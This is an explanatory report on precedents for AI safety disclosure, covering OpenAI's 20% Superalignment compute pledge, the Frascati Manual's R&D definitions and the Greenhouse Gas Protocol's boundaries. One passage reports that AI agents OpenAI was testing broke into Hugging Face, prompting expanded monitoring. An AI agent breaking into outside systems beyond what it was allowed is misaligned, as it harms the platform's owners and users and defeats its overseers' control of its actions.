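# Precedents for standard AI safety disclosure: research statistics, carbon accounting, sustainability standards and cybersecurity filings

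## What a disclosure standard has to settle

A disclosure standard is a published set of rules on what an organisation reports, how it defines and measures those items, and to whom it reports them. Governments use such standards to compare research spending, and companies use them to report greenhouse gas emissions, sustainability risks and cyberattacks. No such standard exists for AI safety effort, meaning the people, money and computing power that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its AI systems. Developers publish a fair amount about their safety work, but each describes it in its own terms, so outsiders mostly cannot compare effort between companies or track one company's effort over time.

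This report covers four older standards that had to deal with the same difficulty in other fields. The questions they had to settle are easiest to see in a case where nobody settled them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Research teams inside a lab compete for it, so this looked like a serious promise.

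The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it never got anywhere near the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

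Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike had already written in public that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team probably got much less than it expected. The reporting does not quite establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no agreed meaning.

The first thing to settle is the period. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company meant to spread the 20% over the four years, and gave three possibilities. The table shows each as percentages of one year's use of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The figures for the back-loaded version are based on an assumed 1% in each of the first three years, the lower of the two figures the source mentioned.

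| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Back-loaded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The team would get four times as much compute overall under the most generous reading as under the other two, and twenty times as much in the first year as under the back-loaded one. A team that received 1% in its first year would have had a strong grievance under the top row's reading but none under the bottom row's. Kahn's sources compared what the team got with the full 20%. Falling short of that after ten months proves a breach only if the company owed 20% every year.

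The denominator was clearer, at least in the original wording. "Secured to date" fixed the base at July 2023, although OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" meant only chips already running or also chips on order. Later descriptions soon dropped "to date". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include everything the company would buy until 2027. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted a tweet in which Leike himself called it "20% of compute". These are very different promises for a company that is buying chips quickly. If, for illustration, OpenAI's compute grew tenfold in four years, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 2% of what the company had at the end.

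A standard also has to define the numerator, which here is the work that was supposed to receive the compute. OpenAI pledged the compute to a problem rather than a team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and it described its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as additional. A defender could therefore argue that alignment work elsewhere in OpenAI counted towards the 20%, and that Kahn's sources, who knew one team's budget, could not see the rest. OpenAI did not make that argument to Kahn, and it would be hard to test because after May 2024 there was no separate unit with its own budget to add up.

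OpenAI also named nobody to check whether it kept the pledge. Outsiders have had to rely on accounts from people who talked to a reporter despite fearing they would lose their jobs or their shares in the company, and such accounts are a poor way to verify the percentage pledged.

### Newer figures with other denominators

OpenAI published a second 20% figure in August 2026. AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by expanding the automated systems that watch its models during training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce outputs. Fortune (2026) described the figure as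 a 20% burden on "aspects of training", but training also involves adjusting the model after it produces outputs, which takes additional compute. Neither version relates to the 2023 pledge, but someone who saw only the two 20% figures might well conclude that OpenAI had kept its pledge after all.

The following month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered a more careful number, with a stated denominator and period. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported. The estimate covers only one week, though, and one large training run could presumably change the share a good deal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how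 much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each lab divides its compute. Anthropic also said that it planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such metrics.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic itself cautioned that the compute share does not reflect its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers who write, argue and read transcripts, and still report a very small share.

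Such details matter a great deal when a rule sets a minimum percentage, as some people have proposed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that splits all its compute among customers, safety research and research on making models more capable. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used by customers. If customers used half of a lab's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. The lab would then meet a 5% legal minimum for safety measured against research compute but fall short of one measured against total compute.

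Gan's results also depend on the numerator. In his baseline, a lab that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed can lower it to 51% by moving compute from customers to safety research early. These levels depend on his assumptions, and when he starts from a 25% risk instead, it falls to 14%. More relevant here, he finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows what the safety technology will look like has little downside, unless safety work also makes models more capable. That is a large exception. OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of a current alignment technique. The same technique helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use.

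Even a lab with full access to its own records has trouble classifying its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the compute for experiments with the company's Astra models between July 20 and August 6, 2026 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Those runs were both training experiments on its most advanced model and tests of safeguards, so someone has to decide which category to count them in. Counting people also depends on definitions. For the same analysis, OpenAI defined "researcher" as any member of its research organisation, including managers and the people who build infrastructure. It called its own efforts preliminary and asked for "shared standards of measurement" across the field.

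Without a standard, outsiders have to rely on what is public. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the labs' safety shares from their publications, which Google's Gemini model sorted into categories. One commenter noticed that the count had missed Anthropic posts that appear only on a separate alignment site. Another objected that Google DeepMind's apparent safety share is reduced by the large amount of scientific work it publishes unrelated to its language models, and that no lab publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Leaving out that capabilities work raises every lab's apparent safety share. The blogger promised a second version, but better scraping cannot recover unpublished work.

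### Boundary, materiality and assurance

In accounting and statistics, a boundary is the rule that decides which activities, or which parts of an organisation, count towards a reported figure. Two of the problems here are boundary questions: whether a test run of Astra counts as safety work, and whether DeepMind's biology belongs in the base.

Materiality is the test of whether information is important enough to report. Financial materiality requires a company to report what could reasonably influence investors' decisions. Impact materiality requires it to report significant effects on people or the environment, whether or not investors care. A dangerous flaw that a lab fixes quietly and cheaply might need to be reported under impact materiality but not under financial materiality.

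Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether reported information follows stated rules. It has two levels, and the higher one resembles a financial audit. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm that the company added up its safety compute correctly under its own definition, but not that the 6% is comparable with another lab's figure until the labs share a definition.

### Inputs, practices and events

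So far the discussion has mostly concerned inputs, meaning the money, staff and computing power that go into safety work. A standard can also require organisations to report their practices (policies, tests and governance) and events (chiefly incidents). Each category needs different rules. For inputs, the rules must set a unit and a boundary. For practices, they must require descriptions specific enough for a reader to tell if the company stopped following them. For events, they must set how serious an event has to be to require a report, and how soon the report is due.

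AI companies already publish some information about inputs, practices and events. The 6% is an input. OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is a practice. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic gives figures for one of its own practices. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers, IT之家 reported. The Hugging Face break-in was an event, and the compute OpenAI then used to investigate it was an input. Experts gave Fortune estimates of between $4 million and $15 million for that compute. Nobody outside the company knows the total, and no rule establishes whether responding to an accident the company itself caused counts as safety effort.

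Reports of one kind can mislead without the others. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7. It reported that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed then fell by 59.2% in a week, but that allocation to its other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed. An accurate account of the practice alone would have given the wrong impression of where the compute went.

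### The four regimes

Each of the four precedents is a regime, meaning a written standard, the institutions that maintain it and the people who use it.

The Frascati Manual, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first issued in 1963, shows national statisticians how to count the money and staff that go into research and development, so it covers inputs. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which two non-profit organisations launched in 1998, shows companies how to add up their emissions. Emissions are an output, but companies mostly calculate them from the fuel they burn and the electricity they buy, so the protocol is closest to the standards for inputs. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, and its successor, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), founded in 2021, set standards for the sustainability information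 that investors need. These standards mostly cover practices, with some measures of inputs and events. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011 and adopted binding rules in 2023. The rules cover events, by requiring reports of serious incidents, and practices, by requiring a yearly description of how a company manages the risk.

Three questions apply to each precedent. The first is how it settled what counts. OpenAI's pledge broke down over which work counted, what the 20% was a share of and which years it covered. The second is why organisations adopted the standard. OpenAI made its pledge voluntarily and had no duty to report progress, but a standard is useful for comparison only if many organisations follow it, including some that would prefer not to. The third is who checked the figures, what access they had and which rules they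 checked against.

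## The Frascati Manual and the boundary of research and development, from 1963

National statistical offices follow the Frascati Manual when they measure research and development (R&D), so that Italy's total, for example, is roughly comparable to Canada's. The manual is probably the closest of the four precedents to the problem of measuring AI safety effort, because it has to define the limits of a kind of work that companies like to be seen doing.

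In June 1963 the OECD gathered national experts on R&D statistics at the Villa Falconieri in Frascati, near Rome, to discuss a draft by the British economist Christopher Freeman. They produced the *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, which is almost always called the Frascati Manual after the town. New editions followed in 1970, 1976, 1981, 1994, 2002 and 2015. The 1976 edition added the social sciences and humanities. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) improved the guidance on service industries and on research that crosses borders. The seventh and latest edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is one of the most substantial revisions so far, according to its foreword. The central definition has barely changed since 1963, and most of the revisions have been to the guidance around it.

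An eighth edition does not seem to be on the way. According to a draft of the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), in February 2025 the working party that maintains the manual did not envisage a wholesale revision "for the time being" and preferred to add guidance on the most pressing problems. The OECD published the final version of the software guidance that June. In late November 2026 the OECD website listed the 2015 manual and its supplements, but no successor.

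### The definition and its five criteria

The manual's full term is research and experimental development, which the OECD defines in chapter 2 of the 2015 edition as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. It covers basic research, which has no particular use in view; applied research, which is aimed at a particular use; and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes. Studying a class of chemical reactions to understand it is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a plastic with certain properties is applied research, and scaling the process up from the laboratory is experimental development.

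A definition this broad is not much help to someone with a list of projects and a survey form. The 2015 edition therefore spells out five criteria that earlier editions had left mostly implicit, and a project has to meet all of them:

- It must be novel. A company's findings have to be new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so copying a competitor's product or taking it apart to learn how it works doesn't count.
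- It must be creative, in the sense of resting on original and non-obvious ideas. Processing data is not R&D, but developing a new method of processing data can be.
- It must be uncertain. At the outset nobody can say exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- It must be systematic, which means that someone planned it, budgeted for it and kept records of the process and the outcome.
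- It must be transferable or reproducible. Other researchers have to be able to use the results, so the knowledge can't stay in one person's head.

A company can meet the last criterion while keeping its results secret, as long as it writes them down for its own researchers, and a failed project counts as much as a successful one. The uncertainty criterion is stricter. In its software guidance, the OECD specifies that the uncertainty must be scientific or technical, so doubt about whether anyone will buy a product does not make its development R&D. The creativity criterion requires a human researcher's contribution, which probably seemed a safe assumption in 2015 but is less safe in labs where AI agents do part of the research.

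The OECD's medical examples show how the criteria separate activities that may involve much the same procedures and instruments. A routine autopsy to find the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D.

### Main purpose and the hard cases

Much company work serves two aims at once. An engineer who tests a new engine is learning something and also getting a product ready for sale. The OECD usually classifies such work by its primary objective, which is a main-purpose test.

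The test is easiest to follow with prototypes. Suppose a company is developing a pump for corrosive liquids. Its engineers build several prototypes, run each with a different chemical until it wears out, and change the design if the results are bad. All of this is R&D, however many prototypes they build. The R&D ends when they have made the last modifications and satisfactorily completed the tests. If the company then makes a few more copies to meet an urgent order, that work isn't R&D, even if R&D staff do it.

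The same reasoning applies to pilot plants. Running a small chemical works counts as R&D while its main purpose is to gain experience and collect engineering data, for example to test hypotheses or set the specifications of the finished product. The company may sell what the plant makes without deducting the proceeds from its R&D costs. Once the plant switches to normal commercial production, running it no longer counts as R&D, even if it is still called a pilot plant.

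The OECD makes an exception to the main-purpose test for some large projects that are only partly experimental. The first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers, for example, also has to generate electricity or break ice, and its builders use mostly existing technology. The OECD counts only the additional costs that come from the experimental nature of such a project. This is sensible, but someone has to estimate what an ordinary power station or icebreaker would have cost.

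Trial production mostly falls outside the boundary. Once a prototype works, the main aim is to start production, and the factory has to retrain staff and adjust machinery. Engineers may spend weeks finding the best settings for automatic welding equipment, but the OECD does not count this as R&D, even if they learn a good deal. Some problems that turn up at this stage need new research, which the OECD calls "feedback" R&D and does count. The line is especially hard to draw in military aviation, because after the first test flights a new fighter bomber may need up to ten more airframes to integrate it with other air defence systems. Some of that work is novel and some is routine, and the OECD admits that finding the cut-off takes "engineering judgement".

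Earlier editions of the manual summarized this boundary in a rule the OECD took from the US National Science Foundation. Under that rule, work is R&D while its primary objective is to make further technical improvements. Once the product is "substantially set" and the aim becomes to develop markets, plan production or get a production system running smoothly, the work is no longer R&D.

Clinical trials would be hard to classify under this rule. A late-stage trial tests whether a drug works, but the company also runs it to get permission to sell a drug whose formula is already fixed. The OECD settles this by convention. Trials in phases 1 to 3, which come before approval, can count as R&D for international comparisons. Phase 4 trials, which continue after the drug is on the market, count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. The convention is somewhat arbitrary,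 but countries that follow it will classify the same trial the same way.

The Frascati Manual excludes routine tests from R&D, even if R&D staff carry them out. It also excludes routine compliance with standards and regulations, and data collection that is not an integral part of an R&D project. For example, blood tests at a medical check-up are excluded, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is R&D. A lot of safety testing on AI models is close to this boundary.

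A weakness of the main-purpose test is that outsiders can't observe a purpose. Two companies could honestly classify the same test on the same kind of machine differently. The requirement to keep records helps, because a project plan written at the start is some evidence of what people were trying to do, but the same company writes the plan and fills in the survey form.

### Software

Statisticians have had more trouble with software than with anything else. It is one of the main reasons, and possibly the main one, that people write to the OECD for clarification. In the new guidance, the OECD concedes that the 2015 manual should arguably have given software more space.

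Under the 2015 rules, a software project is R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Qualifying work includes new operating systems, original encryption techniques and more efficient algorithms based on new methods. Building a website with existing tools, adding features to an application and testing security by standard methods do not qualify. Debugging counts only if it happens before experimental development ends.

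Part of the difficulty is that people in the software industry use "development" for nearly everything they do, which is easy to mistake for the D in R&D. Programmers also go back and forth between versions, since they can repair crashed code and run it again the same afternoon, as they could not with a crashed aircraft. There may therefore never be a moment when the prototype is finished and the product begins.

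Routine code can still count as R&D if it belongs to a larger project. The OECD suggests asking whether the larger project is R&D, whether it needs the software, and whether the software serves only that project. A laboratory that writes a routine program to record readings from its instruments can count the cost as R&D. If it also sells the program, it has to split the cost or leave it out.

The guidance goes through a machine learning project stage by stage. The table summarises the draft, which the OECD presented as a first reflection.

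| Stage | Treatment in the OECD's draft |
|---|---|
| Planning | Technical questions count, legal constraints do not |
| Data preparation | Counts only as an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project |
| Building and training the model | In most cases experimental development at best, even if staff call it research |
| Evaluation | Resembles a phase 3 trial; depends on what uncertainty it resolves and whether the R&D needs it |
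| Deployment | Resembles a phase 4 trial; depends again on the uncertainty |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Strongest presumption against counting it, unless the whole cycle has to start again |

The OECD also draws on advice from HMRC, the British tax authority, which decides what software work qualifies for tax relief. HMRC accepts testing if the results feed back into development, but rejects tests that developers run only to confirm that a program works once they have resolved the technical uncertainties. The OECD adds that machine learning work may become more routine as companies automate it, making it doubtful that some of these projects are R&D.

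Large sums depend on these judgements. In the United States, nearly 43% of business R&D in 2021 went to software products or software embedded in other products. In the United Kingdom, software development accounted for £10.3 billion, or 18.5% of all business R&D, in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics report *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025). But the American survey asks companies to include the total cost of any R&D project with software applications, even if it also has other applications, while the British figure covers a single product group. The two countries therefore have no comparable figure for software, even though they share a definition of R&D.

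### Counting people and money

The Frascati Manual measures staff both by headcount and in full-time equivalents. A person's full-time equivalent is the number of hours they actually spend on R&D in a year, divided by the hours in a normal full-time year. Ten engineers who each spend 40% of their time on research count as ten people but four full-time equivalents. Someone who joins a research team in July and works on nothing else counts as half a full-time equivalent for that year.

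It also divides the staff into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. A "researcher" in a company is often someone who runs a development project, and a "technician" may be a junior programmer, so the OECD recommends that surveys use job titles people recognise. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, but under this division some of the people who build its infrastructure would presumably be technicians or other supporting staff.

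The main rule for measuring R&D spending is to count it where people perform the research, not where the funding comes from. Suppose a government gives a company £10 million for research. The company spends £6 million in its own laboratories and pays a university £4 million for a separate project. All three can truthfully report spending on research, but adding up their reports gives more than twice the real amount.

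| | Spent on or paid out for research (£m) | Performed in-house (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 10 | 0 |
| Company | 10 | 6 |
| University | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 10 |

Surveys ask performers where their money came from as a separate question, so that the information about funding isn't lost.

The rule is harder to apply when a company buys a service. If a contractor carries out a self-contained R&D project, the contractor reports it, even though the customer books the cost as a research expense. If the contractor only supplies routine programming for the customer's own R&D project, the customer includes the purchase and the contractor reports no R&D for it. Mistakes here can change a national total. Ireland once based some of its survey questions on the concept of R&D investment, and business R&D seemed to jump in a single year because companies had included purchases of knowledge from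 research that others had performed abroad in earlier years (OECD, 2022).

Governments also want to know what research is for, so the manual has a separate method for sorting public research budgets by socio-economic objective, such as health, energy, the environment or defence. Spending is classified by the funder's main purpose. If a defence ministry pays for research on treating burns, someone has to judge whether the programme is mainly military or mainly medical. Officials can compile these figures from budgets, so they are available sooner than survey results. But they show what governments meant to pay for, and the totals don't usually match what research performers report.

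### How a voluntary manual became compulsory for companies

The OECD cannot make companies report anything, and it describes even its model survey questions as "of a voluntary and indicative nature". Any obligation to report comes from national law. In Great Britain, the ONS runs its business R&D survey as a statutory survey under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947. The OECD sees a general movement towards compulsory surveys among its members, although in 2022 Belgium, Chile and Germany were still limited to voluntary ones.

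Statistical offices had good reasons to use the manual: it gave them a ready-made method, and ministers wanted to compare their country with others. The European Union and UNESCO helped to spread it beyond the OECD's members. The 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring an economy, adopted the Frascati definition and reclassified R&D from a running cost to an investment. From then on a country's R&D figure fed into its gross domestic product, so a statistical office could not drop the survey without damaging much more important numbers. Many governments also use the same definition, or a similar one, to decide which companies qualify for tax relief.

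Companies got confidentiality in return for reporting. R&D spending can reveal a good deal about a company's strategy, so the OECD recommends that surveys keep individual answers secret, and statistical offices publish only totals for industries, regions and countries. This probably made compulsory reporting much easier to accept. However, the public can use the surveys to compare countries, such as Britain and France, but not individual companies. When an industry has only a few firms, as might be the case with AI developers, even a total may reveal what one of them spends.

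### Checks without an audit

Nobody audits the survey forms. In Britain the ONS relies on validation, checking for answers that seem wrong. The electronic questionnaire checks entries as the company types them. A system then flags returns in which spending has changed sharply from the year before or the parts don't add up to the total, and staff may contact the company. They also chase the firms whose answers matter most. Companies may give estimates when they lack actual figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation, a separate body, reviews the quality of the published statistics, and in June 2026 it restored the accredited status of all the survey's results from 2022 onwards.

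These checks are good at catching a misplaced decimal point but much weaker at catching a company that has always counted routine engineering as research, because its figures will be consistent from year to year. The ONS acknowledges that it can be difficult to get businesses to keep to the Frascati definitions. In the software guidance, the OECD suggests warning signs, such as very high capital spending within R&D year after year, or a company that reports plenty of R&D and almost no other spending on innovation. It also worries that companies are becoming less willing to separate R&D from other technical work, and says the problem is hard to measure because statistical secrecy stops experts from examining the returns together.

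The OECD in turn checks the figures that countries submit. It can refuse them if it suspects a serious problem, but it says the review depends entirely on countries being forthcoming.

Survey answers cannot simply be checked against companies' audited accounts. The US accounting rules describe research and development in terms that the OECD considers highly comparable to its own, but the figures still differ. A multinational's accounts combine its subsidiaries worldwide, whereas a survey is meant to cover one country. The customer and contractor problem applies here too. Accounts also spread the cost of a laboratory over its useful life, while the manual counts the spending in the year it occurs. In the United States such capital spending came to $52.8 billion in 2021, out of $634.1 billion of business R&D.

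Some companies don't publish a figure for R&D spending. Amazon told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it researches, designs, develops and maintains products simultaneously, and that any line between R&D and its other work would be imprecise. The OECD points out that Amazon's accounts nevertheless list R&D tax credits that the company has not yet claimed. To claim them, Amazon would presumably have to separate R&D from its other work.

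### Britain's missing £16 billion

In September 2022 the ONS (2022) announced that it had been underestimating British business R&D. It raised its figure for 2020 from £26.9 billion to about £43.0 billion, an increase of 60%.

The warning sign came from HMRC, which publishes the R&D spending on which companies claim tax relief. Its total for the 2020–21 tax year was £11.2 billion higher than the survey's total for 2020. In most countries with both kinds of data, the survey gives the larger figure, because not every company that does research claims relief. Legitimate differences between the two sources could explain only part of the British gap. For instance, tax claims can include research that a company buys abroad, which came to about £2 billion in 2019–20.

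When the two offices matched their records company by company, they found that firms in both datasets had reported broadly similar amounts, which suggests that companies' reading of the definition was not the main problem. The problem was the survey's list of companies, which had about 40,000 businesses in Great Britain, while HMRC's data represented around 84,600 companies across the UK. The ONS added a business to its list only after another survey identified it as doing R&D. Those surveys covered all large firms but only a random sample of small ones, so a small firm that had never been sampled could not get onto the list. The method dated from the 1980s, when large companies did most of the research, and the ONS had hardly changed it since.

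As a quick fix, the ONS used its Annual Business Survey, which records whether firms do R&D but not how much they spend on it. For each size band and product group, it compared the number of R&D firms in that survey with the number in its R&D survey, and scaled up the spending estimates to match. This assumes that the missing firms spend about as much on average as similar firms on the R&D survey's list, an assumption the ONS checked against tax records. It corrected the 2018 figures, then applied the growth rates it had already published for the next two years. The estimates for Scotland and Wales more than doubled.

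An error of this size is unusual. According to the OECD, other countries that improved their coverage of small firms had raised their totals by 20–30% at most. An American survey of businesses with fewer than ten employees found that they added only about 1% to the total. These comparisons raise the question of whether the ONS overcorrected. It has since replaced the correction with a much bigger survey, which grew from about 5,400 businesses to 38,500 for 2022 and then settled at around 20,000. The total for 2024 was £55.6 billion, before adjusting for inflation, so the higher level seems to have lasted.

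The time the repair took is less reassuring. Research Professional News' *Office for National Statistics knew of discrepancy in business R&D data* reported that an OECD official had told the ONS years earlier that it needed to investigate its business R&D data. Throughout that time Britain had an accepted definition, a compulsory survey and a professional statistical office, yet the main figure was far too low. Validation could not have caught the error, because it only examines the forms that come back. An independent source of data was needed to show that thousands of firms had never received a survey form.

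### Relabelling for a tax cut in China

Companies gain little by exaggerating on a confidential survey, but they can save money on tax relief by relabelling, which means moving existing spending into the favoured category without changing the work. The ONS article quoted an HMRC estimate that error and fraud made up 4.9% of the cost of British R&D tax relief in 2021–22, and 7.3% in the scheme for smaller companies. HMRC's later estimates, made after it examined a random sample of claims, were much higher.

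The best-known measurement of relabelling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues, 2021), a study of a programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for certified high-technology firms. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D, which from 2008 was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

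Because the lower rate applied to the firm's entire profit, a small increase in reported R&D could save a lot of tax. A hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million would need 9 million yuan of R&D to qualify. If it had spent 8.9 million, reporting another 100,000 yuan would save it about 3 million in tax, so it would be tempted to count other expenses, such as travel, as R&D.

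Using administrative tax records, the economists found unusually many firms just above the thresholds and too few just below. This alone doesn't prove relabelling, since a firm might really hire another engineer to reach the threshold. But Chinese firms recorded R&D under administrative expenses, so the economists also looked at the rest of that category. Other administrative expenses, as a share of sales, dropped abruptly at the threshold, as one would expect if firms were relabelling ordinary overheads as R&D.

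To estimate the amount, they modelled how each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk and trouble of relabelling. They concluded that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The exact percentage depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses is visible in the records themselves. Firms also had to apply for certification, so the relabelling got past at least some official scrutiny.

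The rest of the reported R&D was real, and the economists estimated that doubling a firm's real R&D would raise its productivity by 9%. Their simulations favoured a threshold over an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common. Proposals such as the AI Futures Project's minimum share of compute for safety research would give labs just below the line a similar reason to reclassify work. The Chinese evidence suggests that a threshold can produce both additional real work and substantial relabelling, and the reported total alone won't show how much of each there is.

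## The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, from 1998

Companies mostly report their Greenhouse Gas Protocol results under their own names, unlike their answers to an R&D survey, so anyone can look up what a particular airline or software firm reports. The arithmetic is fairly simple. A company multiplies an activity, such as the litres of diesel it burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas each litre releases. Deciding which emissions belong to which company is much harder, and many of the arguments since 1998 have been about that.

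### Companies and campaigners write a standard together

By the late 1990s many companies were trying to measure their emissions, and they kept facing the same questions about whether to count emissions from the electricity they bought, the products they sold or their joint ventures. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, has published recollections from people who helped answer them. WRI had started a climate initiative with BP, General Motors and Monsanto, and a common way of measuring emissions quickly became its priority. Around the same time, WRI discovered that the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a Geneva-based coalition of large companies, was working on something similar. Janet Ranganathan of WRI went to London to meet David Moorcroft of the WBCSD, and a conversation in a pub led to a partnership.

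The GHG Protocol partnership dates from 1998. Its steering group included environmental groups such as WWF and companies such as Shell, Norsk Hydro and Tokyo Electric, according to GHG Protocol's *About Us*. Moorcroft remembered the relationship between industry and campaigners in those years as "awful". Ranganathan brought them together because she expected people to use rules they had helped to write. "A standard only becomes a standard if it's widely used," she said. These are the founders' memories, and they probably make the process sound smoother than it was. But she was right that companies would use the rules.

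The partners tested a draft with companies and published the first edition of the Corporate Standard, the protocol's core document, in September 2001. They published a revised edition in 2004. WBCSD's *GHG Protocol Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* reproduces the revised edition's introduction, which describes the changes as too small to affect most companies' results. As of December 2026, the 2004 edition is still current, although GHG Protocol has added separate standards and guidance on value chains (2011), purchased energy (2015) and land use (2026).

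### Whose emissions they are

A company first has to set its organisational boundary, which determines the operations it includes. The 2004 standard offers three ways to do this. Under equity share, a company counts the emissions of each operation in proportion to its ownership. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of operations whose policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, which are usually those in its consolidated accounts. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of operations where it has the authority to set the working rules.

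Suppose a company owns 40% of a plant that emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and the owner of the other 60% runs it. The company reports 400 tonnes under equity share and none under operational control. The two owners' reports add up to 1,000 tonnes if both use the same method, but to 600 or 1,400 tonnes if they use different ones.

| Methods chosen | 40% owner (tonnes) | 60% owner and operator (tonnes) | Total |
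|---|---|---|---|
| Both use equity share | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Both use operational control | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minority owner uses equity share, operator uses operational control | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Minority owner uses operational control, operator uses equity share | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Financial and operational control usually give the same answer, but Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* lists oil and gas companies among those for which they may differ. For example, one company might own most of an oil field and include it in its accounts while a minority partner runs the drilling. The majority owner would then count the whole field under financial control, and the partner would count it under operational control. Franchises raise the same issue. Climate Leaders, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, adopted the Protocol's boundaries. Under its rules,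 a restaurant chain counted all of a franchised restaurant's emissions if it had operational control of the restaurant, and none otherwise.

In 2001 the partners expected companies to report by both equity share and control. The 2004 edition still encouraged this but let companies choose one, on the grounds that not all of them needed both figures. This made reporting cheaper, but readers comparing two oil companies could no longer count on finding figures calculated the same way.

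A working draft described in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would narrow the choice by removing equity share, which only 2% of companies that publicly disclosed emissions to CDP, a disclosure body, chose in 2023. The draft recommends financial control, so that a company's emissions cover the same businesses as its accounts, but still allows operational control for companies that explain why they prefer it. The expert group considered requiring financial control for everyone but held back, partly because other rules now refer to the Protocol and differ from one another. The European Union's standard requires financial control, while the ISSB's permits several methods.

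Under the same draft, making reports more comparable would become one of the standard's stated objectives for the first time. The 2004 objectives mention consistency and transparency, but not comparability between companies. A company could meet the standard by always using the same method and describing it clearly, even if its closest competitor used a different one.

### Three scopes, and why they double count

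After deciding which operations are its own, a company sorts their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what it emits directly, such as from its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 is what others emit to produce the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, from the mining of its raw materials to the use and disposal of its products. The 2011 standard divides scope 3 into 15 categories, including purchased goods, business travel, commuting and investments.

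Ranganathan recalled that one of the more difficult points in the negotiations was how far a company's responsibility extends. The scopes resolved it. Companies that followed the 2004 standard had to report scopes 1 and 2, while scope 3 was optional. This gave campaigners a definition that covered the whole value chain while letting companies put off measuring most of it.

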